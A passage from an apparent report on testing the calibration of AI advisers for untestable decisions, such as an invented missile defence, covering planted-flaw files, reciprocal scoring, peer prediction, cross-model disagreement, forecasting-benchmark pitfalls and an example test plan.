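An examiner can prepare two copies of the file on a planned operation, both with a simulation that gives a 98% chance of success. In the first copy, the simulation and the intelligence report both put the number of enemy decoys at 40. In the second, the report still gives 40, but the simulation's manual shows that the simulation included only ten. An adviser that gives the same estimate for both copies has either missed the contradiction or ignored it.

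The examiner should prepare a third copy with a harmless change, such as a different but equally good method of generating random numbers. An adviser that lowers its estimate for this copy as well is reacting to any change and hasn't recognised the flaw. Without the third copy, the examiner could mistake that reaction for recognition of the flaw.

The size of the drop also matters, and sometimes the adviser's earlier answers determine how large it should be. For the invented missile defence, the adviser gave a 20% chance of success if the sensors can't tell warheads from decoys. If the examiner adds conclusive evidence that they can't, the estimate should drop from 62% to about 20%. A drop to 55% would be in the right direction but would contradict the adviser's earlier answer.

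This test can be more exact when the odds are known. In the leak example, the correct answer falls from 96% to 87% and then 76% as the memo gives a wider range for the secret letter, so an examiner can check whether the model's answers fall by the same amounts. In the company example, a forecaster who makes the best possible use of a complete memo is wrong 2.6% of the time about whether the company defaults. The error rate rises to 10.8% when the memo omits the company's cash reserves and to 16.7% when it also omits upcoming repayments, so an adviser that stays equally sure across all three memos isn't accounting for the missing information.

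Failing to react to a planted flaw is strong evidence against an adviser, because the information it needed was in the file. Passing shows only that it can find flaws like the planted ones. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, because the examiner had to put a clue in the file. The builders of a real simulation may have left no trace of what they overlooked.

### Agreement with other forecasters

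Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict what other good forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two separate teams, and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the others to work hard and honestly has no better strategy than to work out the answer as well as they can.

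Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of expert forecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the experts.

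Researchers had two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters estimate how 13 possible American policies would affect Covid deaths. Such estimates are as hard to check as predictions about a strike that a leader never orders. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes the same method for disasters that could end civilisation, where accurate feedback would come too slowly or not at all.

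The paper on reciprocal scoring lists four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may be lazy, may collude, may expect the others to be biased and copy the bias, or may know something the others don't. Karger and colleagues address the last problem by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

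Large teams don't solve the problem when intelligence is secret. Suppose an adviser reads a classified report that nobody on the other team is cleared to see, and the report lowers its estimate from 80% to 40%. The adviser would score best by continuing to say 80%. Both teams therefore need the same intelligence, but then any mistake in it can mislead them both.

Shared error is a serious danger for AI advisers. If ten forecasters each make an independent error of about 20 points, the typical error of their average is about 6 points. If all ten rely on the same wrong count of decoys, the average is still wrong by 20 points, and each forecaster gets a perfect score for agreement. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly on most of the experiments on which Claude Opus 4.7 did badly, so a panel of different companies'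 models may be less diverse than it looks.

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score an answer using other people's answers. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because two advisers who answered "it will work" to every question would always agree. One remedy is to take how often their answers match on the same question and subtract how often they match on different questions. These two advisers would score zero, because both rates are 100%. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls such answers uninformative because they don't depend on anything the adviser has observed.

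*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores one model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict what a third will say. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong, but people who don't understand it can't predict the expert's answer. A well-informed dissenter can therefore score well under this method, but not under reciprocal scoring.

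In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents rated one another's answers to questions about common misconceptions. These ratings correlated at 0.90 with the agents' actual accuracy, compared with 0.54 for their self-ratings. However, the paper warns that a group of agents could agree with one another and still be wrong, and that familiarity with the questions may have helped. Agreement about a disarming strike would be weaker evidence, because the agents could not have seen the answer before.

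### Setting two advisers against each other

An examiner can learn more from disagreement between models than from agreement. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having a second model read the first model's answer and calculating how low a probability the second model assigns to the wording. The examiner can then check improbable answers more closely, even though nobody knows the right one.

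Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use disagreement between two models to correct one of them. In their example, a strong model gives a 10% chance of success to half of a set of investments and 70% to the other half, which implies that 40% of the whole set will succeed. A weaker model, already known to be calibrated, gives 50% to all of them. The two models can't both be calibrated on the same investments, and a trader could profit from the contradiction whatever happens.

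If the weaker model is calibrated, half the investments will succeed. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, that makes the strong model's forecasts consistent with that rate is to raise them to 20% and 80%. The corrected forecasts still distinguish good investments from bad ones. Kong and colleagues prove that such a correction improves the expected score whatever the individual outcomes, as long as the weaker model is calibrated. Nobody can establish that the weaker model is calibrated for untestable operations. If the true success rate were 40%, the same correction could make a calibrated strong model worse.

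An examiner who can find out only some of the answers can compare advisers' accuracy by checking the questions on which they disagree. When two advisers give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that question can't affect which of them is right more often. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) tested this in 108 comparisons, in which at least two models disagreed on about 21% of the cases on average. The answers to those cases were always enough to identify the most accurate model, but never enough to identify the model whose confidence was the best guide to its mistakes, because a model can be confidently wrong about a case on which every model agrees.

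Other scores have a similar problem. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) consider F1, which gives no credit for correctly rejecting something. Suppose two advisers sort ten objects into warheads and decoys and disagree about three. The first calls all three warheads, the second calls all three decoys, and only one is a warhead. The second adviser is right more often. But the examiner can't tell which has the better F1 score without knowing more about the seven objects they agreed about, even if the examiner knows there are four warheads in total.

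### How ordinary forecasting tests go wrong

None of these methods measures calibration on real events. To measure that, the examiner still needs surrogate questions, which are easy to choose or score badly.

Researchers often save time by asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can give away the answer. Suppose testers in 2025 ask a model to imagine that it is 2021 and say whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the testers can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another.

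Search engines can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for Wuhan and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured its virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. An examiner who tests an adviser on past first attempts at something should expect the same problem, because spectacular failures are easier to find than forgotten ones.

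A model may also copy human forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, every model that could see a prediction market's price, from an untrained open model to Claude Opus 4.5, ended up close to the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. Testing an adviser this way would overrate its forecasts about untestable operations, because those have no market to copy.

Ranking forecasters by score can reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election, and each of the two candidates has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes one candidate will win, and so answers every question with 0% or 100%, scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but in a contest among many forecasters, a gambler who guessed right will probably come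 first. Ranking advisers creates the same incentive when their estimates for several operations all depend on one assumption about decoys.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that even an honest and impressive Brier score doesn't mean a leader can take the probabilities at face value. Suppose an adviser says 99% about events that happen 90% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.098, barely worse than the 0.090 it would get for saying 90%, and far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A leader who needs a 95% chance of success would wrongly act on this adviser's estimate. The examiner should therefore report calibration separately, especially for estimates near the threshold at which the leader would act.

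### A plan for the missile defence

An examiner could combine these methods as follows for the invented defence against five missiles. The pass marks here are examples. The examiner should set pass marks before seeing any answers and hide the planted flaws from the developers so that they can't train the adviser to find them.

| Test | What the examiner does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Asks separately for the chances of success, of failure and of each condition | The answers fit together to within 5 points |
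| Wording | Has a supporter, an opponent and a neutral official describe the same facts, and asks ten times about each version | The three averages are within 5 points of one another |
| Planted flaws | Prepares 20 files with a serious flaw and 20 with a harmless change | The estimate falls clearly for at least 18 of the flawed files and at most 2 of the others |
| Known odds | Invents 500 defences, some with faults that several interceptors share | The average error is below 8 points |
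| Component tests | Collects forecasts before 60 real tests of sensors and interceptors | The results are consistent with the stated probabilities |
| Second opinion | Gives the same file to a separate panel of people and a different AI | None: the examiner investigates any large disagreement |

The invented defences let the examiner, who knows how likely shared faults are in each one, check whether the adviser allows for them. The component tests can't show this because they use forecasts of single shots.

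The component tests also have limits. If the adviser correctly gives each of 60 independent tests a 90% chance of success, luck alone could easily produce anything from 50 to 58 successes. The examiner could detect serious overconfidence, but not the difference between 90% and 87%.

Suppose the adviser passes every test and puts the chance of stopping all five missiles at about 60%. The examiner could tell the leader that the estimate follows from the adviser's stated reasons, that it doesn't depend on who described the defence, and that the adviser usually notices the kinds of simulation errors that the examiner planted. The examiner could add that the adviser's estimates for 500 invented defences were off by less than 8 percentage points on average, and that its forecasts of real component tests showed no clear miscalibration.

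The examiner couldn't say that the real defence has a 60% chance of success, or that the estimate is within 8 points of the truth, because the real defence may have a weakness that none of the invented ones had. They also couldn't say that the adviser is calibrated on real attacks, because it has never forecast one with a known outcome.

A failure would change what the examiner could report. If the adviser failed only the planted-flaw test, its 60% might only repeat what the simulation implies, and the examiner would have to tell the leader that the estimate adds no independent check on the simulation. If it failed only the wording test, the leader could still use the average of its estimates for the three descriptions, but would have to allow for the spread between them.

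A second adviser might also pass every test but give the defence a 45% chance. The test results wouldn't show which adviser is right, but the examiner could compare the numbers behind the two estimates. If both advisers give 90% when the sensors can cope and 20% when they can't, the second must put the chance that they can at about 36%, compared with 57% for the first. The advisers therefore disagree about the sensors, and a trial against realistic decoys could help settle that without a real missile attack.
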